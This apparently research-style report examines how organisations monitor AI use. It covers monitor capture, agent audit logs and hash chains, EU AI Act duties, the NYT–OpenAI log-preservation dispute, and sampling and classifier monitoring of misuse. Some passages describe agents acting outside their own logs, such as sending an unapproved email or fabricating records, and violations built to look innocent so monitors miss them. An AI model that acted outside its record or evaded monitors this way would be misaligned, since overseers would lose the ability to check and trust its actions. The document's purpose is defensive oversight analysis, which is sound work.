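Beim's report is an unusually frank account by people who were there, but interviews after a crisis are prone to hindsight bias, and the report makes no comparison with another regulator. Complaints continued after Congress strengthened supervision. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*, held six years after the crisis, a senator said that former employees had brought "troubling reports" about examination teams.

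Studies of many banks are more favourable to having examiners nearby. In 1983, a regulator of savings institutions moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its staff. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that supervision weakened for a time and that the institutions the office covered took more risk than others. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after a national bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail.

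So examiners can restrain banks even if some are too deferential. But these studies compare more supervision with less, not resident examiners with visiting ones, so they can't show how close an examiner should be to a bank.

Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied leniency more directly by comparing federal and state supervisors of the same banks. They could do this because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. The state supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. The state supervisors' leniency looks more like the result of a shared outlook than of a bargain, and the Gujarat reforms might have done little about it.

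### When the monitor is too loyal to the sender

The political commissars of the Soviet Red Army had the opposite problem. After the revolution of 1917, the Bolsheviks needed experienced officers but didn't trust those who had served the old regime, so they attached a commissar to each officer to keep watch. The commissars held the same rank as the officers and could countermand their orders or remove them, according to the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars*.

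This arrangement, known as *dual command*, gave the government a loyal observer in the unit who could also stop a disloyal order. It also made two people share responsibility for decisions that often had to be quick. Many officers and soldiers despised the commissars, and the Soviet Union's military opponents exploited that resentment.

The Soviet government changed its mind about commissars several times. It abolished them in August 1940 to give commanders full authority, according to the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940). It brought them back in July 1941, less than a month after Germany invaded. The stated reason, in the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), was that war had complicated commanders' work and they needed help from political staff.

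In October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the government abolished the commissars again. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942) traces the system to a "certain distrust" of commanders during the civil war and says that commanders had since proved their devotion. It adds that keeping commissars could hinder the command of the troops and put the commissars themselves in a false position. TIME's *World Battlefronts* reported at the time that a commander no longer had to consult a political colleague before making a decision.

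The decree is a wartime government's public explanation, and that government had good reason to flatter its officers. Nobody measured how many battles dual command affected, and the army had many other problems in 1941 and 1942. Still, a government that cared intensely about loyalty twice decided that the harm from this form of monitoring outweighed its benefits.

The 1942 decree replaced commissars with deputy commanders for political work, who served under the commander. It also moved the commissars with the best military preparation into command posts. Political staff stayed in the units but no longer shared command.

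An overseer of AI systems can make the same separation. A monitor who must approve every use of an agent becomes a second manager, which gives staff a strong reason to work around the monitor, perhaps by using a personal account. A monitor who only observes and reports interferes less with the work, but someone outside the unit must then be able to act quickly on the reports. If an agent could do serious damage within minutes, the overseer may reasonably want to give the monitor emergency power to stop it but no say in routine decisions.

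### What the usual remedies can do

Paying monitors from outside the unit removes the host's simplest means of influencing them. Outside pay was one of the reforms that worked together in Gujarat, and the lack of it was an obvious weakness at Boeing. Under rules Congress changed in December 2020, the FAA must approve each representative a manufacturer selects, but the manufacturer still pays them. Outside pay isn't enough, since the New York Fed's examiners were deferential even though no bank paid them. Paying monitors more may not help by itself either. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

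The same question of who pays arises for outside evaluators at AI companies.

*Random assignment* prevents a unit from choosing a monitor with a reputation for leniency, and prevents a monitor from winning future work by being lenient. If units are specialised, the overseer could draw at random from the monitors qualified for each kind of unit, because someone who understands insurance claims may be useless in a hospital. Random assignment doesn't prevent monitors from becoming friends with a unit's staff later.

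*Rotation*, which moves monitors to a new unit after a fixed period, is the usual answer to those friendships. Tirole recommends making supervisors switch agents fairly often, because unspoken bargains depend on a long relationship. Before the trial, Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, but 29% of audits were still false. Each new auditor also depended on the plant for work, so rotation didn't change the incentive.

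Rotation also loses what monitors have learned about a unit. Tirole notes that consultants, who work with each firm only briefly, are expensive and often see less than insiders would. If a monitor needs six months to learn what normal work looks like in a unit, learning takes up half of a one-year posting but only a sixth of a three-year one. No workable posting is short enough to prevent capture if it can set in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee believed. Frequent moves could even make deference worse by producing the inexperienced, unsure monitors whom other interviewees described.

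Having two organisations take turns as monitor may be a better compromise. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, state and federal bank supervisors could each return to a bank they knew, and the stricter federal supervisors regularly corrected the state supervisors' leniency. The state supervisors partly undid this by raising ratings again at their next turn, so the overseer would have to decide whose judgement to follow when the two disagree.

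A *cooling-off period* bars monitors from working for a former host for some time after they leave. US law, for example, makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they join a bank they were responsible for. Laffont and Tirole warn that in industries where expertise is scarce, people may refuse a monitoring job if such a rule closes off their best career. De Chiara and Schwarz find that letting monitors take the host's job only after certain kinds of report usually works better than a complete ban. The overseer can use this condition to keep the job from becoming a reward for leniency.

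The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a later job in industry makes monitors lenient. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. This fits better with banks hiring regulators for their knowledge of the rules than with banks rewarding lenience. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A cooling-off period is therefore a sensible precaution, but it would not address the deference that Beim described or the local loyalties of state supervisors.

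Back-checks can work against both bargains and changes of outlook. A monitor who hides a breach risks exposure, and one who no longer recognizes one can learn that an outsider does. But the second person must be able to examine the same thing. Gujarat's technical agency could return to the same chimney two weeks later and take another reading. Nobody can go back to a conversation that a monitor had in a corridor, or watch a team make a past decision again. A second reviewer can read the same 200 interactions with an AI system that the monitor read, but only if somebody kept a record of them.

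## How do logs record what an AI system did, and who controls them?

Several machines can each record part of one interaction with an AI system. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a legal file and email the summary to a client. The request typically goes from the employee's application through a *gateway*, a checkpoint that some organisations put between their units and outside AI services. It then reaches the provider that runs the model. The model's answer includes an instruction to send the email, which a mail server carries out.

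### Where the record comes from

The provider can record the model's input and output text. If 300 offices share one customer account, the provider may not know which office sent the request. Its log also can't show whether the email arrived. The gateway can add the names of the unit and the employee, but it doesn't record requests that bypass it. Only the application can record whether the employee edited the draft before accepting it. The mail server's record shows which address received which attachment, but not why the attachment was sent.

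Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, compares such records in an invented case. A firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, a separate server that issues permissions shows that an employee approved the recipient and the attachment at 10:02:11. The firm's mail gateway shows the same attachment going to the same address four seconds later. For another email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the permission server has no record of an approval. An overseer with only the agent's log would probably have counted both emails as approved.

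Few agents come with a second record of this kind. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents. In all of them, only the *harness* wrote the record. The harness is the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to tools.

### What an entry has to contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months after the launch, a loan officer passes on the customer's complaint. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what standing instructions and settings it had, and who approved them. In many organisations, this information is spread across configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and email threads.

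An entry that keeps these facts together might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 10:02:14 | Which rules were in force |
| Unit and user | Office 117, claims handler 8 | Whom to ask about it |
| Model version and settings | June release, instructions version 12 | Whether an update changed the system's behaviour |
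| Input | The request and the files the agent read | Whether a file contained a planted instruction |
| Output | A proposal to email the summary | What the model asked to do |
| Rule check | Allowed under email policy, version 3 | Whether the automatic safeguards worked |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and what the screen showed them | Whether the approval covered this action |
| Action and effect | Delivered to the client's address | What actually happened |

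*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar set of eight fields for agents. It separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran, because the two can differ. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because that reasoning varies between providers and versions and raises privacy concerns.

A log entry can be useless if it leaves out a small detail. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agents requires a log to name the action, but not details such as the recipient. An entry that reads "email sent, approved" can't show whether the employee approved an email to a client or to a journalist. Separate fields also make entries easier to find. In a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues on artificial records, a search of the safeguards field returned only relevant events, while about one in 77 results from a plain text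 search was relevant.

Even a full log entry records little about how people worked with the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles or people not exercising oversight, and that records of inputs, outputs and errors miss these. An approval field shows that someone clicked, but not that they read anything. As a partial measure for a tool that drafts doctors' notes, Ojewale and colleagues suggest tracking how often doctors accept a draft with minimal edits.

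### How long records last and who can read them

Records have to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice a problem. If the bank's customer complains two months after the conversation, a log that keeps entries for 30 days will no longer contain it. How long records are kept often depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), administrators at organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise decide how long to keep conversations. When people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts delete a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days.

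An organisation can keep records for years and still let very few people read them. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key. An auditor investigating three of a thousand events receives three keys, which can't open the other 997 entries. But the organisation chooses which keys to hand over, so the auditor depends on its cooperation. A court could also compel the organisation to surrender the key that opens every entry in a batch.

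### A hash chain with three entries

Someone with access to a log may want to change it after an incident. A *tamper-evident log* doesn't prevent this, but it lets a checker detect later changes or deletions. Most designs use a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can find a second text that gives it too. In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each code from the new entry and the code before it:

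codeᵢ = H(codeᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who linked codes in this way to time-stamp documents.

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose an agent makes three payments. Each payment gets a code, found by multiplying the previous code by 37, adding the payment in dollars and keeping the last three digits. The starting code is 1.

| Entry | Payment | Code in the original log | Code if someone changes $950 to $95 |
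|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 157 | 157 |
| 2 | $950 | 759 | 904 |
| 3 | $80 | 163 | 528 |

If someone changes the second payment to $95 and does nothing else, the entry no longer matches its code, 759. If they replace that code with 904, the third entry stops matching. The log looks sound again only once they have recalculated every later code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that such a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the code held elsewhere. An outsider who had saved the original final code, 163, would see that the log now ends in 528. Giving the code to an outsider is called *anchoring*, and with a real hash function the outsider learns nothing about the payments.

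Changes can easily go undetected with the toy function, since a payment of $1,950 gives the same code as one of $950. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two texts with the same code.

The protection depends on who holds the anchor. If the company that operates the agent also keeps the only copy of the codes, an overseer still has to trust the company, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the codes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Two organisations in a dispute can then check a record without agreeing beforehand whom to trust. Entries written since the last anchor remain unprotected, so frequent anchoring is safer.

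In their tests on artificial records, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering. It added 512 bytes per event, and anchoring cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. If each of the 600,000 daily interactions in the 300-unit example counted as one event, the system would add about 307 megabytes of storage and $14 in anchoring costs each day. The cost would be higher for agents that take many steps, but it would still be a poor reason to leave a log unprotected.

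### An intact log with a missing email

If the agent also made a fourth payment, of $5,000, that the software never recorded, the log would still end in 163, and so would the outsider's copy. The codes would also match if the agent had paid $9,500 but the software had written $950. A hash chain preserves whatever the software first wrote, even if it was wrong or incomplete.

At Zhao's invented firm, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows who sent the email.

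A short proof in the same work shows why better codes can't help. It compares two versions of a month with identical agent logs: one in which the agent sent only approved emails, and one in which it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. Anyone who reads only that log must reach the same verdict on both, so they can never safely conclude that the agent complied. A breach is much easier to prove, because one unapproved email is enough if the record of approvals is complete.

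*Hearsay* tested what readers can detect in a record that only the harness wrote. Five harnesses ran 14 tasks, and both AI models and a panel of people examined the results. Some readers identified what had gone wrong in up to nine out of ten runs, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations that the researchers had made to the records. Zhao reports that, in the same project, a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers had planted, while a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none.

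The test was small and used planted errors, and a second record would do worse in an office where the agent had other ways to act. The result is still a strong reason to have a component the agent doesn't control, such as a mail gateway, write its own record. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't try to ensure that every event reaches their recorder, so even their system would need this kind of check.

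### Where logs don't reach

Under zero data retention, the customer can still keep its own copy of prompts and answers. If it doesn't, an investigator has only traces such as a delivered email. When a customer runs the model on its own machines, its administrators can switch off or edit the log, and no outside host has a copy to compare it with.

A computer on an offline network can log as thoroughly as any other, but someone has to carry its codes to an outsider by hand. On a classified network, security staff may need to review even a 32-byte code before it leaves, and reading the log entries requires a clearance. An outside overseer therefore depends on cleared people within the organisation.

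Staff who use unapproved AI tools leave even fewer records. An office's network log may show that a work computer connected to an AI service, but usually not what the employee asked. A personal phone using its own connection doesn't appear in that log.

These gaps can matter a great deal even when they are a tiny share of traffic. The three offending units in the 300-unit example together produce 60 violations a day. If their staff move 30 of these to personal phones, the organisation's log still covers 99.995% of the original traffic but misses half of the violations.

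### Reasons to keep less

The people who hold records have divided loyalties too, as embedded monitors do.

| Record-holder | Reasons to keep records | Reasons to keep or share less |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | To find misuse and fix faults | Customers want privacy, and opponents can use records in court |
| Deploying organisation | To investigate complaints and prove it followed the rules | Storage and review cost money, and a log may show that managers knew about a problem |
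| Cloud host | To send bills and protect its machines | Developers and customers pay it to keep their data confidential |
| Outside custodian | To provide the service it sells | A strict custodian may lose the client, and a leak could make it liable |

Most of these reasons are respectable, so it is hard to tell when someone is using one to hide a bad reason. A hospital protecting its patients and a company hiding a fraud may both ask for zero data retention. In Tirole's model of capture, a supervisor hides evidence that already exists. A record-holder can more easily arrange in advance that there won't be any. Nobody has to lie, and if software deletes everything after 30 days, an investigator may find no decision to blame anyone for.

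Companies may also withhold information from one another. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to examine hiring software built on another company's model. EU law requires the company that builds the hiring system to show that the system complies, but the company may need technical details that the model's developer keeps secret. The employer that uses the software may then struggle to oversee it.

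An outside custodian could hold the logs, but the earlier question of who pays the monitor applies here too. If the deploying organisation chooses the custodian and can replace it at will, it is in much the same position as the pollution auditors in Gujarat before the reforms.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft shows how these interests conflict. The newspaper sued in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems. In January 2025, the court began to consider OpenAI's deletion of ChatGPT conversations that might be evidence. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats users had deleted, and asked for a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not".

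OpenAI's later replies didn't say whether it would do this without an order. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang therefore ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she replied that it was too early to weigh the burden against the need, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

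OpenAI said the newspapers were speculating that they might find something useful, and that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. OpenAI stored the conversations separately, where only a small legal and security team could access them. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. It also didn't affect customers who had chosen zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

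The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep preserving logs as of 26 September 2025, with some exceptions. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI keeps the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve the logs of accounts linked to website domains listed by the newspapers.

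The two sides next argued over who would choose the sample. The newspapers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search for conversations that involved the newspapers' work and hand over only those. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. Conversations without newspaper text could still help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. The district judge thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected users well enough.

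An overseer also benefits from an unfiltered sample of log entries. If the record-holder selects entries by keyword, the overseer sees only the kinds of problem someone already thought to search for.

In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). In August, it told the court that it had not violated the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The wider case was still awaiting a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

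It is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI resisted mainly to protect its users or itself, and either motive could have led it to the same policy. The timing of the order matters more for monitoring, because it came almost a year and a half after the lawsuit began and could only save conversations that OpenAI had not yet deleted.

### Privacy and the surveillance of workers

OpenAI had to keep the chats of many people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Someone who had deleted a conversation about an illness could reasonably object to OpenAI keeping it. Logs at work raise a further problem because they record what employees did as well as what the AI system did. They may include questions that employees were embarrassed to ask a colleague, or a draft complaint about their manager.

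An employer could use such a log to rank staff or to look for union organisers. The rankings would often be wrong because careful checking can look like idleness, as the study of people supervising a coding agent found. Employees who expect this may switch to their phones, so the log would contain less of what the overseer wants to see.

An organisation can restrict who reads the log by barring line managers, requiring two people to open an entry and recording each access. These rules are worth having, but they last only as long as the organisation follows them and no court overrides them. The preservation order, for example, overrode OpenAI's deletion rules for more than four months.

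Another reply is *aggregation*, reporting totals instead of individual entries. In the 300-unit example, a single total for the organisation would hide the violations, which make up 0.01% of all interactions. Totals for each unit would show a rate of 1% in three units and zero in the rest, without identifying any employee. But in a team of three, a unit total comes close to identifying someone. Aggregation also requires software that can recognise a violation. Investigators still need the original entries to find out what happened.

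Technical designs can reduce the conflict further. *aiAuthZ* erases the contents of old entries but keeps their codes, so the chain still passes its checks and shows that each decision took place. If a complaint comes after that, nobody can read the erased text. Zhao recommends that the second, independent record contain only the fields a checker needs, with limits on access and retention. For the firm's emails, those fields could be the time, sender, recipient and the attachment's code, without the message.

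### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these choices compulsory for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI used as a safety component in certain products. The Act calls the company that puts such a system on the market the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
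| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise; inform workers before using the system at work |

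The Act originally applied these duties to uses such as hiring from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for those uses, which are listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so these duties won't cover classified military networks.

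Article 12 of the Act requires logs to capture events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. But the Act doesn't list the data to record for most systems, and the aai-institute advises companies to decide based on their own risk assessments. Zhao objects that a duty to record events doesn't settle which records would prove a particular claim or who should write them. A provider could therefore meet Article 12 with a log that only its own software writes.

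Articles 19 and 26 limit the duty to keep logs to those under the provider's or deployer's control. A deployer whose hiring tool runs on the provider's machines may control few of the logs, so it would have to keep fewer of them. It would need a contract to get access to the rest.

Keeping logs for six months is long enough to cover many late complaints, but at 600,000 interactions a day, the organisation with 300 units would hold records of about 110 million interactions at any time. Its ten reviewers, who together read 2,000 a day, would need 150 years to read them all.

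## How do auditors find rare misuse in millions of records?

Auditors can't read every record when six months of them would take 150 years to read, so they often begin with a *random sample*, in which every record has the same chance of being selected. They can use this sample to draw conclusions about the records they didn't read, whereas the longest or most recent records may differ from the rest.

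### Reading at random

If a share p of the records are violations and reviewers read n records at random, the chance that they come across at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of records break the rules, the chance that n randomly chosen records contain no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the 300-unit example, 60 of the 600,000 daily interactions break the rules, so p is 1 in 10,000. The ten reviewers together read 2,000 interactions a day, so they have about an 18% chance of finding at least one violation in a day and an 86% chance in ten days.

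If the same ten people worked as embedded monitors in ten randomly chosen units, they would have about a 9% chance of finding a violation on the first day. Unless they moved, their chance of ever finding one would not exceed 10%. Both groups would come across an average of 0.2 violations a day, but the monitors' finds would come in rare bursts, while the central reviewers' would be spread more evenly.

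These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every violation they read. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught hidden faults 39% of the time. If reviewers recognised violations at that rate, the chance of detection within ten days would fall from 86% to 54%.

As a rule of thumb, an auditor who finds no violations in n records can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the ten reviewers found none in a day, they could rule out only totals above about 900 violations a day, 15 times the real number. Finding one violation is far more informative, because violations in this example cluster in three units. A reviewer who finds one can read 200 more records from the same unit and day, with about an 87% chance of finding another.

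### Letting software read everything

An automated monitor can read all 600,000 interactions. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Each day it flags 54 of the 60 violations and about 600 interactions that contain no violation. The ten reviewers can read all 654 flags in about a third of their time.

Only about one flag in 12 is a real violation, even though the monitor is wrong about just one innocent interaction in a thousand. The general formula, where c is the share of violations the monitor catches and f is the share of innocent records it flags, is:

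share of flags that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

When violations are rare, f matters more than people tend to expect, because it applies to nearly every record.

| Situation | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Violations the reviewers read in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, random reading | None | None | Not applicable | 0.2 |
| Monitor flags 0.1% of innocent records | 54 | 600 | 8% | 54 |
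| Monitor flags 1% of innocent records | 54 | 6,000 | 0.9% | 18 |
| Violations look innocent, and the monitor flags 0.1% of everything | 0.06 | 600 | 0.01% | 0.06 |

In the third row, the monitor catches violations as well as before, but the reviewers have time for only a third of its flags. They would also spend the day reading false alarms, which is when people are most likely to miss a real violation. Still, they would find 18 violations a day, 90 times as many as they would by reading records at random.

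The last row is much worse. If a violation looks like ordinary work, the monitor flags it no more often than ordinary work, or about once every 17 days. A reviewer who opened that record would see nothing wrong with it. Adding reviewers would not help, and neither would a better monitor that still read one record at a time.

### Cheap monitors first, people last

AI companies use some monitors to stop requests and others to find accounts worth investigating. A *classifier* is a program that sorts text or activity into categories, such as allowed and prohibited. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models that block individual requests involving prohibited activity, such as mass data theft.

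Blocking in real time can prevent harm, but it leaves no time for a person to check the decision first, so every false flag interrupts someone's legitimate work. This is a problem in computer security, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. Anthropic sends riskier security requests through a programme that lets defensive practitioners keep using its models.

Monitoring after the fact can be slower and more thorough, but running a powerful model over every interaction is expensive. A common way to save money is to have a cheap monitor read everything and send anything even slightly suspicious to a stronger one. Suppose the cheap monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It passes on 57 violations and about 12,000 innocent interactions. If the stronger monitor keeps 95% of the violations and dismisses 95% of the false alarms, reviewers receive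 54 true flags and 600 false ones. This is the same result as before, but the stronger monitor has read only 2% of the traffic.

The stronger monitor cannot recover the three violations that the weaker one missed. The calculation also assumes that the remaining cases are no harder than average for the stronger monitor to judge. In practice, the innocent records that the weaker monitor flags are probably the confusing ones, so the stronger monitor may dismiss a smaller share of them than it did in testing.

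### When no single record looks wrong

Patterns across many records can reveal misuse that none of them shows alone. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early Anthropic system for finding such patterns without having staff read the conversations. It works in stages:

1. A model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
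2. Software groups conversations whose summaries have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a kind of map.

An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, covering the invented organisation's 600,000 daily interactions would cost about $293 a day, if each counted as one conversation.

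For general research, Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still reveals private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. But Clio can't mathematically guarantee privacy, because its output is free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of ways to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, 20 similar violations in one unit on one day would disappear from the results.

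Anthropic therefore switches off the size threshold and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to look for misuse. A small number of authorised staff can link these results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. This weakens Clio's privacy protections, so an overseer who wants to catch offenders and still protect privacy would need to control access carefully.

Clio's safety runs found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. Another group of accounts used an identical complex prompt to produce sexually explicit role-play. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it also linked requests that a search for matching words would have missed.

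Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unconstrained role-plays on sensitive themes. An overseer who had only an overall error rate would not have known which kinds of use the classifiers handled badly.

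Clio is poor at finding a single extreme case, because one conversation doesn't form a pattern. It also can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. The published research on Clio excluded business customers, though Anthropic ran it on some API traffic for safety investigations. Those runs excluded the accounts of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

The newer designs from OpenAI and Anthropic keep content away from the developer's staff and are meant to reduce that gap. There is no public evidence yet of how much misuse either design catches.

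### What the companies have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Individual tasks looked legitimate, but the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

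Anthropic says in a corrected summary that the AI made thousands of requests at the operation's peak, often several per second. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. It gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the operation had run before anyone noticed. Some sessions spanned several days, and the attackers had time to steal data.

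Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail on how long misuse lasted in two other cases. In one, criminals used a customer's stolen API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, for roughly three weeks. In the other, a campaign against European political parties and media ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Its traffic mixed with that of the keys' owners, so the attacks would appear in a developer's log as activity by legitimate customers. A customer that reviews its own use may notice such misuse more easily, because it knows what work its staff are doing.

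Volume alone doesn't identify misuse. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps whose AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. Most of the accounts had links to networks that resell access to AI models, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through general checks for account abuse. Facts about who was using the model were probably more useful here than the messages.

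In the same report, Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of *illicit distillation*, the covert use of one company's model to train another. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. These are a competitor's accusations, but they illustrate why an overseer should check whether banned activity has stopped or just moved to other accounts.

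OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 similar networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It also found that the people behind them increasingly seemed to use several AI models. Each provider then sees only its part of the operation, much as a branch sees only its part of a company.

A provider's records can also mislead an investigator about what happened outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network whose messages suggested that it was taking thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without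 its help. A monitor would have been wrong to count the refusal as a prevented harm.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned groups of Russian and Iranian accounts. The Russian operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and an outside researcher said this shortcut helped get them caught, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They had also asked for help finding incidents they could take credit for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles with real media outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. If OpenAI linked the articles to the accounts correctly, the operation lasted more than a year, although it may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

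### Why detections don't give a detection rate

These cases show that central monitoring can connect accounts that no local manager could see together. We can't calculate what share of violations it catches, because nobody knows how many occurred.

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The published figures don't show what share of all accounts used for such activity this was. About 92 accounts escaped if it was 90%, and more than 82,000 if it was 1%. The study also included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, so the true number of bans was higher.

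Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Having more customers could also lead to more bans, even if the rate of misuse and the quality of monitoring stayed the same.

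The published cases are also selected. Anthropic says those in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. A company has more reason to publicize an impressive catch than to disclose a campaign it noticed late or a customer it banned by mistake. Such cases show what monitoring can find, but they aren't a representative sample of misuse.

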